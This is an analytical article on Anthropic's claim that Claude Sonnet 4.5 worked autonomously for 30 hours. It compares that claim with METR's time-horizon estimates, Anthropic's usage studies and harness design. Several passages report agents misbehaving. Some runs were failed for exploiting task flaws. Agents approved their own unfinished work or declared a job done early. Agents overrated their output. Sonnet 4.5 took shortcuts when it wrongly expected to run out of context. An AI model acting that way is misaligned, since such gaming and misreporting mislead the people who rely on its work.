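# Anthropic's claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked autonomously for 30 hours

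## What Anthropic announced and what is known about the 30-hour run

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model, on 29 September 2025, marketing it mainly for software engineering. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reported a new high score on a coding benchmark and said in a single sentence that the company had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". Much of the press coverage led with that claim.

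The 30 hours are run time, the clock time for which an AI agent keeps working on a task. Run time differs from human task time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the same task and which researchers use as a measure of difficulty. Either can be longer than the other. An agent may finish in five hours what would take a programmer a month, or spend a day making no progress on something a programmer would fix in a morning. METR, an independent evaluator, soon estimated that the same model succeeds half the time on software tasks of about two hours' human task time. This does not contradict Anthropic's figure, which measures run time. Anthropic staff members Prabaker and Wilson (2026) made the same distinction in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, explaining that METR's hours stand for a human expert's time and not for uninterrupted running.

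### How an agent runs for hours

A language model on its own takes in text, returns text and stops. To keep it going, engineers use a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and restarts it when needed. The harness sends the model its instructions and the history of the job so far. The model replies with a request, such as to run a command or edit a file. The harness carries out the request, which counts as one tool use, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. A model working this way is an agent, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop".

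The history grows with every tool use, and a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit, called the context window, was ordinarily 200,000 tokens for Sonnet 4.5. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one.

Earlier agents tended to lose coherence on long jobs as errors accumulated and context windows filled, according to *Anthropic says its new AI model "maintained focus" for 30 hours* (Edwards, 2025, Ars Technica). Models gradually recall each token less accurately as the window fills, which Anthropic's engineers call "context rot". They attribute it to the models' design, in which every token can affect every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs and the model tracks each pair less well as n grows. Once the window is full, the harness has to summarise or discard part of the history, and may lose a detail the agent needs later. Prabaker and Wilson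 add two failures less related to memory. Agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context with a feature half built, and they approved their own unfinished work, such as a button that did nothing.

Anthropic shipped a memory tool and a context-editing feature with Sonnet 4.5, but two months later its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* still described consistent progress across several context windows as an open problem. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit, so engineers had to build resets into the harness. These problems don't rule out a 30-hour run, but they do mean that such a run would depend on the harness as well as the model, and Anthropic's launch post did not describe the harness it used.

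### From one run to an ability

Anthropic cautiously wrote that it had "observed" the model "maintaining focus", which could describe a run with pauses, restarts or a person checking in. Later in the same post, an early customer made a stronger claim, that the model "handles 30+ hours of autonomous coding", which implies that it does so routinely and without human help.

*Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge, gives the most concrete description of a product, reporting that the model spent 30 hours coding a chat application like Slack or Teams. The model produced about 11,000 lines of code, by Anthropic's count, and "only stopped running when it had completed the task". In the second paragraph, Field presents this one run as a general capability, "its ability to operate autonomously for 30 hours straight".

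Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, also described the model building an entire application, but with "minimal oversight". This implies some oversight, and how much it helped the model depends on what it involved. Typing "continue" twice in 30 hours would not have helped much, whereas pointing out a broken login page would have been part of the debugging.

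It is also unclear where the run took place. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, told Reuters that it was one customer's, according to Dastin, Seetharaman and Sriram (2025), in *Anthropic launches Claude 4.5, touts better abilities, targets business customers*. According to the same report, the model also built a web app from scratch in internal tests, apparently separately from the run. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best AI model for coding*, the Anthropic researcher David Hershey spoke of early trials with some enterprise customers, rather than one, and of "up to 30 hours", whereas the launch post gives "more than 30". Either the two sources describe different sets of runs or one of the figures was rounded.

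Maginative's *Anthropic Says Claude Sonnet 4.5 Is the World's Best Coding Model* adds that, in the enterprise trials, the model set up database services, bought domain names and performed SOC 2 security audits, all without human intervention. SOC 2 is a standard for how companies protect customers' data. Only an independent accounting firm can issue a formal report, so the model presumably checked an application against the criteria. It is unclear whether the chat app came out of these trials.

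News coverage dropped Anthropic's hedges. Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* states a general ability in its title, and the article repeats it as "can work for 30 hours or more on its own". The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 is designed to tackle coding tasks* presents the 30 hours as a design goal. VentureBeat began with Anthropic's statement that the model can maintain focus for that long, and ended by describing "AI systems capable of sustained coding work for 30 hours" as a fundamental shift in how people build software. A single run is enough to justify Anthropic's word "observed", but "can" leads readers to expect that the model will do it again on their own tasks. Anthropic offered no evidence for that beyond the testimonial.

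Reporters compared the 30 hours with a seven-hour figure for Claude Opus 4, which has a similar history. When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, a manager at the e-commerce company Rakuten said that the model had "coded autonomously for nearly seven hours" on a complex project, as Goldman and Nolan reported in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (2025). By September, reporters were describing seven hours as the model's limit, although the manager had not mentioned any failure after that time in the quoted remark. Nolan wrote that Opus 4 "could operate autonomously for only seven hours", and Maginative wrote that it lasted about seven hours "before losing the plot".

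Between the two anecdotes, the reported run time rose from seven hours to 30 in a little over four months. That is a factor of 4.3, which would be a doubling every two months. But at the same launch, Axios reported, Anthropic described a pattern in which its new models handle tasks twice as complex every six months. Both can be true only if run time and complexity grow at quite different rates, so neither is a good stand-in for the other.

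### The Claude.ai rebuild and some arithmetic

Anthropic publicised a second long job, rebuilding Claude.ai, its web app for chatting with Claude. BGR's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Launches With A Surprise Experiment* reports, based on a company demonstration, that Sonnet 4.5 was the only Claude model to produce a working version. Anthropic said the run took about 5.5 hours and more than 3,000 tool uses.

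Anthropic's Alex Albert gave an interview to TBPN, a technology talk show, around the launch. According to TBPN's written summary, *Alex Albert on Claude Sonnet 4.5 launch* (2025), Anthropic rebuilt its own frontend (the part of the product that users see) in 20 to 30 hours, using Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the company's coding agent. That is about four to five times the 5.5 hours given for what sounds like the same job. There may have been two rebuilds, Albert may have included the time people spent around the run, or the summary may have confused the rebuild with the 30-hour chat app. The summary is second-hand and the 5.5-hour figure is better attested, but the discrepancy shows how little outsiders can establish about these demonstrations.

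Spread over 30 hours, 11,000 lines come to 367 an hour, or about six a minute. If a line of code takes ten tokens, that is one token a second, while models of this kind generate tens of tokens a second. Writing out the final code would therefore have taken an hour or two at most. The other 28 hours or so went to reading files, reasoning, running tests, rewriting, and waiting for commands to finish. The line count does not show how much of that time was useful. It does not measure quality either, since a good programmer might have built the same application in half as many lines.

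The rebuild involved 3,000 tool uses in 5.5 hours, or one every 6.6 seconds. At the same pace, a 30-hour run would contain about 16,000. If each added only 200 tokens to the history, the total would be 3.2 million tokens, or sixteen full context windows, so the harness would have had to condense or clear the history many times.

If each tool use carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that the agent never repaired, the agent would complete 3,000 tool uses without such a mistake about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000), and 16,000 almost never. To finish such a job, an agent has to catch and fix most of its own mistakes, and its ability to do so is what was impressive if the runs went as Anthropic described them.

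The pace of tool use is less informative. One customer in the launch post praised the model for running several commands at once, so the 3,000 tool uses were not necessarily sequential. An agent could also reach a similar count by repeatedly reading the same files.

### What Anthropic left out

Edwards noted on launch day that Anthropic "did not provide specific details about the tasks". Anthropic gave more detail in the announcement about its testing on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real issues from open-source software projects. It disclosed the number of problems (500), the number of trials (ten), the model's two tools, its token budget and a sentence added to the prompt, which urged the model to use tools "ideally more than 100 times". For the 30-hour run, neither the announcement nor the interviews included the chat app's specification or code, the tests it had to pass, a log of human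 interventions, the number of attempts or the cost. Anthropic did publish its prices, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, but nobody can calculate the cost of the run without token counts. When Prabaker and Wilson gave their talk in 2026, Wilson again mentioned runs of roughly 30 hours without naming a benchmark.

Without the tests, it is unclear what "completed" means. A person may have used the chat app for a week and found it sound, or the agent may only have declared itself finished. The agent's declaration alone would be weak evidence. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic reported that agents reliably overrate their own output, and that applications from its earlier harnesses, one of which used Sonnet 4.5, often looked impressive but had real bugs when someone tried to use them.

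In February 2026, four months after the launch, Anthropic published a much longer job in a form that outsiders could inspect. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes how he set 16 agents, all running the newer Claude Opus 4.6, to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents took in 2 billion tokens and generated 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build a bootable version of the Linux operating system, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

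Carlini released the compiler's code and listed its faults. The compiler uses GCC, an established open-source compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. Its own assembler and linker were still buggy, and the programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, then published a review of the code. He was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

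Carlini also reported that he did not sit with the agents while they worked, but put most of his effort into their tests and environment. When they began to break old features near the end, he imposed stricter checks. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a new test harness that let them divide the work. "Two weeks of autonomous coding" would be a fair headline for the project but would omit his work, and "30 hours of autonomous coding" may omit as much about the Sonnet 4.5 run.

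Carlini's numbers also show that a long run can consist of many short sessions. Sixteen agents working round the clock for two weeks make 5,376 agent-hours, so the average session lasted under three hours, and a short script started a new session whenever the last one ended. Anthropic's 30 hours may likewise have been one session or dozens. Carlini's loop had no natural end, and he found that an agent left to itself would spend hours running tests instead of making progress.

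If the accounts are accurate, Sonnet 4.5 ran for about 30 hours at least once and produced an application, with some harness, specification and amount of help. A single success is enough to establish that this was possible, which was news in September 2025, but it doesn't establish how often the model would succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Even if Anthropic and its customers tried only once, one success out of one excludes only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence. A company launching a product is also likely to show its best run. To estimate p, someone has to choose the tasks beforehand, run the model on all of them and count the failures as well.

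## How METR tested the same model and why it found about two hours

METR, a research non-profit, runs tests of this kind on many leading models. It measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and reports each model's result as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time.

### From timed programmers to a single number

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. The suite it used to test Sonnet 4.5 had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, while the longest, such as building an expert player for a new board game, take about a day. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The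 human task time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one programmer needs an hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. When it has no reliable timings, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

METR then puts the model in a harness and runs it on every task, usually six to eight times, up to a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Staff review runs that look like cheating and fail those in which the model exploited a flaw in the task. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, failing 14 runs for cheating cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

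Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to the success rates against the logarithm of human task time. The formula in METR's research note on its statistical model comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t the human task time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the fall. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h80, and rearranging gives b = ln 4 / ln(h/h80). The 80% horizon is therefore not a separate measurement. A model that fails a few very easy tasks gets a flatter curve, which lowers its 80% horizon and raises its 50% horizon.

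A model with a two-hour horizon consistently passes some two-hour tasks and consistently fails others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. When a model repeated a task, all its runs had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Because success depends so heavily on the task, an agent can far exceed its horizon on the first attempt if a company picks a suitable task for the demonstration.

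### The estimates for Sonnet 4.5

METR's first estimate for Sonnet 4.5 was 113 minutes, somewhat lower than GPT-5's. In January 2026 METR listed a recalculated figure of 122 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 59 to 252 minutes. Running the same tasks on METR's newer evaluation software gave 164 minutes, with an interval of 71 to 437. METR also introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimate from 138 minutes to 214, but did not include Sonnet 4.5 in that round.

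The estimate rose by about a third, from 122 to 164 minutes, with no change to the model or the tasks. METR compared scores task by task and found no statistically significant difference between the two systems for Sonnet 4.5, so chance may explain most of the rise.

METR calculates the intervals by resampling its own data many times, repeating some task families, tasks and attempts and leaving others out. It refits the curve each time and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. An interval of 59 to 252 minutes means that a different set of similar tasks could plausibly have put the horizon at about one hour or about four. The interval does not measure how long the model ran, and it does not account for errors in the human times or in the shape of the curve.

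Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, because a hard set of tasks lowers every model's estimate. Even so, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote for METR that differences of 10% or 20% are not worth caring about. GPT-5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 13% on the recalculated figures, so the two are effectively tied.

### What the curve predicts for a 30-hour task

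The formula shows how far Anthropic's 30 hours, if read as human task time, would be from METR's result. It requires an 80% horizon (h80), which METR put at 26 minutes for GPT-5 and about 30 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both comparable models. With h at 113 minutes and assuming an h80 of 26, b is 0.94. Predicted success is then 91% on a ten-minute task, 20% on an eight-hour task and 7% on a 30-hour task. An h80 of 20 minutes would raise the 30-hour figure to 10%, and one of 30 minutes would lower it to 5%. Even with h at 437 minutes, the top of the widest interval, and the same b, the model would succeed on only about 21% of 30-hour tasks.

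These percentages extrapolate far beyond most of the data. Only 14 of the 170 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes over 30. Better results on short tasks can also lower the curve's estimates for long ones. As an experiment, METR changed all of a later model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 50% horizon of that model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve could then drop more steeply.

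A little direct evidence supports this. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game built to a specification. The model, in some attempts an early version of it, failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had. The fitted curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max predicts about one success in six on 20-hour tasks, so ten failures are not surprising.

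People also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of METR's data, puts the human testers' fitted success rate at 22% for 16-hour tasks. METR gives this little weight because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks and often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Even so, it would be wrong to judge the model's 7% against an assumed human success rate of 100%.

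### Why the two figures are compatible

METR notes that a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps, so an agent may need well under an hour for a task that takes a person two hours.

The same observation makes the 30-hour run look more remarkable. If Sonnet 4.5 worked three times as fast as a programmer throughout, it did 90 hours of human work, more than two working weeks. The curve above would give it a 2% or 3% chance of completing a task that long. It was probably less efficient than that and spent much of the time on rework. The task probably also suited the model. Programmers have published many chat applications, so the model had likely seen many in training, and an agent can build and test logins, channels and search more or less one at a time.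 METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The parts of a chat app depend on each other more than those problems do, but less than the steps in debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem.

METR also fixed its tasks and pass marks beforehand and counted every failed run, whereas Anthropic reported a single success.

METR's results for a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, suggest that more running time alone would not have raised Sonnet 4.5's time horizon much. METR allowed that model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million.

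### Is the number of hours worth anything?

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth accepted that Anthropic had not claimed 30 hours of human-equivalent work, but he asked what the number does mean if the model can't reliably do two hours of it. Anyone can make a model work for 30 hours by slowing it down. Even GPT-3, a model from 2020, would "work continuously" for any length of time if it were limited to few enough tokens per hour.

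The best reply is that GPT-3 would have produced nothing useful by the end. Sonnet 4.5 reportedly finished with an application, and in the Claude.ai rebuild it used a tool every few seconds, which a throttled model would not do. An agent that keeps going through many context windows and still produces working software has overcome a real difficulty.

This reply is a convincing defence of the run, but its evidence is the application and the tool uses, and the hours add almost nothing. Wyeth is right about the number itself, since a model twice as fast could have built the same app in 15 hours, and the headline would have been less impressive. Readers would have learned more from the number of tokens used or, better, from the finished code and its tests.

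### Run times and horizons side by side

Two months after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI made a similar claim in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), reporting that it had observed the model working on tasks "for more than 24 hours" in internal evaluations. OpenAI had trained the model to condense its own history whenever the context window is nearly full, a process called compaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* noted that OpenAI gave no details of the workloads.

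The table sets the publicised run times beside METR's January 2026 figures, all from the 170-task suite.

| Model | Publicised run time | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | nearly 7 hours | 86 minutes (44–144) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 30 hours | 122 minutes (59–252) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | more than 24 hours | 173 minutes (81–411) |

From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, run time rose about 4.3-fold and the horizon about 1.4-fold. From Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, run time fell by a fifth while the horizon rose about 1.4-fold again. The horizon intervals overlap heavily, so the order of the three models by horizon is uncertain. The table can't be used to convert one measure into the other, because run time is roughly five times the horizon for Opus 4, fifteen times for Sonnet 4.5 and eight times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

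Differences between harnesses may explain some of the mismatch. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and estimated a horizon below an hour, much worse than in METR's usual harness. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse. The comparison was rough because METR couldn't run all the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, but it suggests that software that keeps an agent running for a day won't necessarily help it solve a hard two-hour problem.

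### How far to trust the two hours

METR's test has weaknesses too, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. The most basic is that it has few long tasks. The suite that Sonnet 4.5 took had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human timings for only six of them. The later suite has 31 such tasks, of which people have timed five. One reason for the missing timings is that METR's testers ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR estimates how long the untimed tasks would take people, and its own analysis suggests that a fifth of those estimates are off by more than a factor of four.

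The suite also has few tasks that take around two hours. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted 14 tasks between one and four hours, so passing one or two more can move a model's horizon noticeably. A developer could raise its model's score by training on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which are common in the suite. shash42 also speculated that Anthropic avoids training on cybersecurity for safety reasons, and that this holds Claude models back on tasks of two to four hours. If so, METR's figure would understate what Sonnet 4.5 could do in ordinary programming.

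The choice of curve also affects the estimate, though less. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and the figures for Sonnet 4.5 above predate the correction. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double their 80% horizons. METR's note does not list Sonnet 4.5 among the models it refitted, but a 35% reduction would lower its 50% horizon from 122 minutes to 79, which is still within the published interval.

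In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption in METR's formula that every doubling of human task time adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method mostly changed the estimates for older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and made little difference to the strongest ones. A 50% horizon of about two hours is well above the two-to-30-minute range. An 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes falls within it, so a small change in success rate can change that horizon a lot. The 7% calculated earlier depends on the 80% horizon.

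METR's tasks are also self-contained and come with clear instructions, so its two-hour figure is closer to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time than to what someone who knows the project could do. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks. Kwa put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and guessed that Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

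Automatic scoring is probably the most serious problem for anyone who wants usable code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested such scoring on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in Anthropic's launch post. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, reviewed 296 code changes written by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged, so METR adjusted the results for their strictness. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

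Some rejections were about style, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the problem. Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Opus 4 was mainly in code quality. The tasks were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, and came from a different set than the time horizon tasks. But programs score most of the horizon tasks in much the same way, so two hours probably overstates the length of task on which Sonnet 4.5 would satisfy a maintainer half the time at the first attempt. METR does not regard the rejections as a fixed limit on the models, since better prompting might have prevented many of them. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after review, whereas a developer would normally return an unsatisfactory change with comments.

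## How long the model ran and how often it succeeded in ordinary use

People who use a coding agent in their daily work can send back a bad change, answer the agent's questions and stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of such interactions, many of them in Claude Code, to measure how long agents work before they stop.

### Turns in Claude Code

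The study measures turns, which begin when Claude Code starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 came out, to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

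Thirty hours is more than 70 times the September figure and 2,400 times the median. Anthropic's claim could still be true, because a percentile doesn't show how long the turns above it lasted. In a million turns, a thousand would be longer than the 99.9th percentile, and one of those could have lasted 30 hours without changing the figure.

The turn lengths also come only from interactive sessions, where people interrupt and the model asks questions. A customer's 30-hour run would more likely have gone through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Anthropic has no reliable way to link API requests into sessions, so such a run would look like thousands of unrelated requests. Still, even one-hour runs were very rare in the study among people using Claude Code interactively.

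### Are users holding the models back?

Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, the short turns partly reflect users' caution, and much longer runs might succeed if people allowed them.

One reason for this reading is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users were also gaining trust and attempting bigger projects, and that the product was improving. That is plausible, but a jump could be blurred because the figures are seven-day averages and users may not all switch models at once. The longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January, as the number of users doubled by mid-February. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes a rebound with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which would mean that a new model did make a difference in that case.

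Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

Anthropic also studied its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both came out during those months, so better models could explain both changes even if staff had already been getting all they could from the older ones.

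The comparison with METR is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic compares METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that the first figure is how long tasks take a person and the second is how long the model ran, but still concludes that the figures together suggest an overhang. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the gap could come entirely from measuring different things.

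The reasons for stopping are more informative, although Claude classified them. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Of the times it stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice of approaches, 12% to request credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. A user could have granted the access and approval in advance, so those stops suggest unused autonomy. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Without those interruptions, the agent would have run for longer, but often in the wrong direction.

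Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

Claude also rated how well each user knew the subject of the task. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices' sessions reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests or committed code, 15% of the time. The rate was 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The success rates adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation, but experts may still have chosen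 easier problems in ways the adjustment misses.

Some overhang therefore seems likely, since the agent did more per instruction for people who gave better instructions. But those people were also better at recovering sessions that had gone wrong, which requires the user to be present. Neither study suggests that a typical user could have left Sonnet 4.5 alone for 30 hours and returned to finished work. The later study also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and where very long runs would be most likely.

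### Success rates in the Economic Index

Turn lengths don't measure the quality of the work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated success rates from a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, all from 13 to 20 November 2025. Most of the sample came from Sonnet 4.5, according to a summary by Anthropic (2026).

Claude read each record, judged whether the task had succeeded and estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI. The researchers grouped the records using O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation, and fitted a straight line to success rates against these time estimates. They then found the task length at which the line crossed 50% success, much as METR does with its curve.

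| Setting | Human task time at 50% success | Who chose the tasks | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests | about 2 hours | METR | mostly automatic scoring |
| Anthropic's API | about 3.5 hours | customers | Claude |
| Claude.ai | about 19 hours (extrapolated) | users | Claude |

In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, so the trend line crosses 50% within the range of the data. On Claude.ai, success declined much more slowly, and Appel and colleagues had to extend the line beyond the data to reach 50%. They call the resulting 19-hour figure an extrapolation, but Anthropic's summary omits this and gives the figure alongside the API result.

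The extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in the success rate because the line is shallow. The average Claude.ai conversation had a 67% success rate and an estimated human task time of 3.1 hours. A line from there to 50% at 19 hours drops by about one percentage point per hour. If Claude's estimates of success were five points too high at every task length, the line would reach 50% at about 14 hours.

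The 19 hours are also no evidence of long runs. People spent an estimated 15 minutes on the average task when working with Claude.

Both figures are higher than METR's partly because of who chose the tasks. METR gives every model the same set, whereas users bring tasks they think the model can do and may never try the rest. Letting users choose also makes the measure a poor guide to progress, since they may give a better model harder tasks, which would leave the success rate unchanged.

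On Claude.ai, users can also split a large task into smaller ones and correct each result before continuing. If a person completes a two-day project by guiding the model for an afternoon, that does not show the model could have done the project alone. Such guidance probably explains much of the gap between Claude.ai and the API, where each record is a single prompt and reply.

Using single replies can also make the API results look worse than they were, because some records come from the middle of longer sessions and Claude may have judged unfinished work unsuccessful. The average API record had a success rate of 49% at an estimated 1.7 hours, which seems inconsistent with the line reaching 50% at 3.5 hours. This is probably because the line compares types of task, so common types that often fail count for less than they do in the average.

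The success ratings are also uncertain because Claude made them. The researchers checked them against a person's ratings on a small set of conversations and describe the measures as directionally accurate, not exact. Claude can't see whether a user later found a bug, and it could easily count a failure that nobody mentioned in the conversation as a success.

Even these fairly generous success rates reduced Anthropic's forecast of AI's economic effect. The company had estimated that widespread use of current models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. When Appel and colleagues multiplied the time saved on each task by its success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data. This treats a failed attempt as saving no time, although a failure can add work if someone has to find and undo the mistake. If the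 parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gains from the rest, the estimates fall further, to 0.8 and 0.6 in one of the report's scenarios.

### Why long runs depend on repairing errors

A simple calculation shows why frequent human correction helps so much. Suppose that each action goes wrong with probability e, that the agent later repairs a share r of its errors, and that any unrepaired error ruins the job. The chance of completing n actions successfully is then

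(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

The average Claude Code prompt takes ten actions. If 99.9% of actions succeed and the agent repairs no errors, all ten succeed 99% of the time. For the 3,000 tool uses of the Claude.ai rebuild, the chance falls to 5%, as calculated earlier. To have a 50% chance of completing the rebuild without an unrepaired error, the agent would need to repair 77% of its errors. For the 16,000 tool uses estimated for a 30-hour run, it would need to repair 96%. If 1% of actions failed instead of 0.1%, those shares would rise to 98% and 99.6%.

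Real errors are less uniform than this. Many are harmless, such as a mistyped command that the agent immediately corrects. But a bad early decision about the database can undermine all the work that depends on it. Errors also cluster in particular tasks, as METR's repeated runs suggest. On a long run, the agent may also have to notice a mistake after the harness has cleared the agent's memory of it.

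### What harnesses fix and where they fail

In its November 2025 post on harnesses, Anthropic compared a long-running agent to a project staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift. When one agent left a feature half built, the next one had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the app working again. Later in a project, a new agent would see that much of the app already existed and declare the job done.

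These failures occurred even with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model than Sonnet 4.5. Running in a basic loop that summarised its history, Opus 4.5 did not build a production-quality app when told only to "build a clone of claude.ai". Anthropic had publicised Sonnet 4.5 doing a similar job two months earlier. Presumably that demonstration used a better harness or more detailed instructions, or its "working version" was well below production quality.

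Anthropic's solution was to use the first session to prepare the project for later ones. In that session, the model writes a setup script, starts a progress log and expands the user's request into a list of features, all marked as failing. The list for the Claude.ai clone had over 200. In each later session, the model makes a limited amount of progress, leaves the code in order and writes a note for the next session. Unfinished features stay marked as failing, which makes it harder for the model to declare the project complete too early.

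Tests then catch errors that the notes miss. BestHub's *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, a summary of the method, describes how the agent begins each session by starting the app and running a basic test, so that it doesn't build on broken code. The agent also operates the app through a browser, as a user would, which exposes bugs that are not obvious from the code. It can't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, so it misses some bugs that involve them.

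When Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Sonnet 4.5, it found that the model kept track of how much of its context window remained. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it appeared to expect to run out of room, even with plenty left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model's estimates of the remaining space were very precise but consistently too low.

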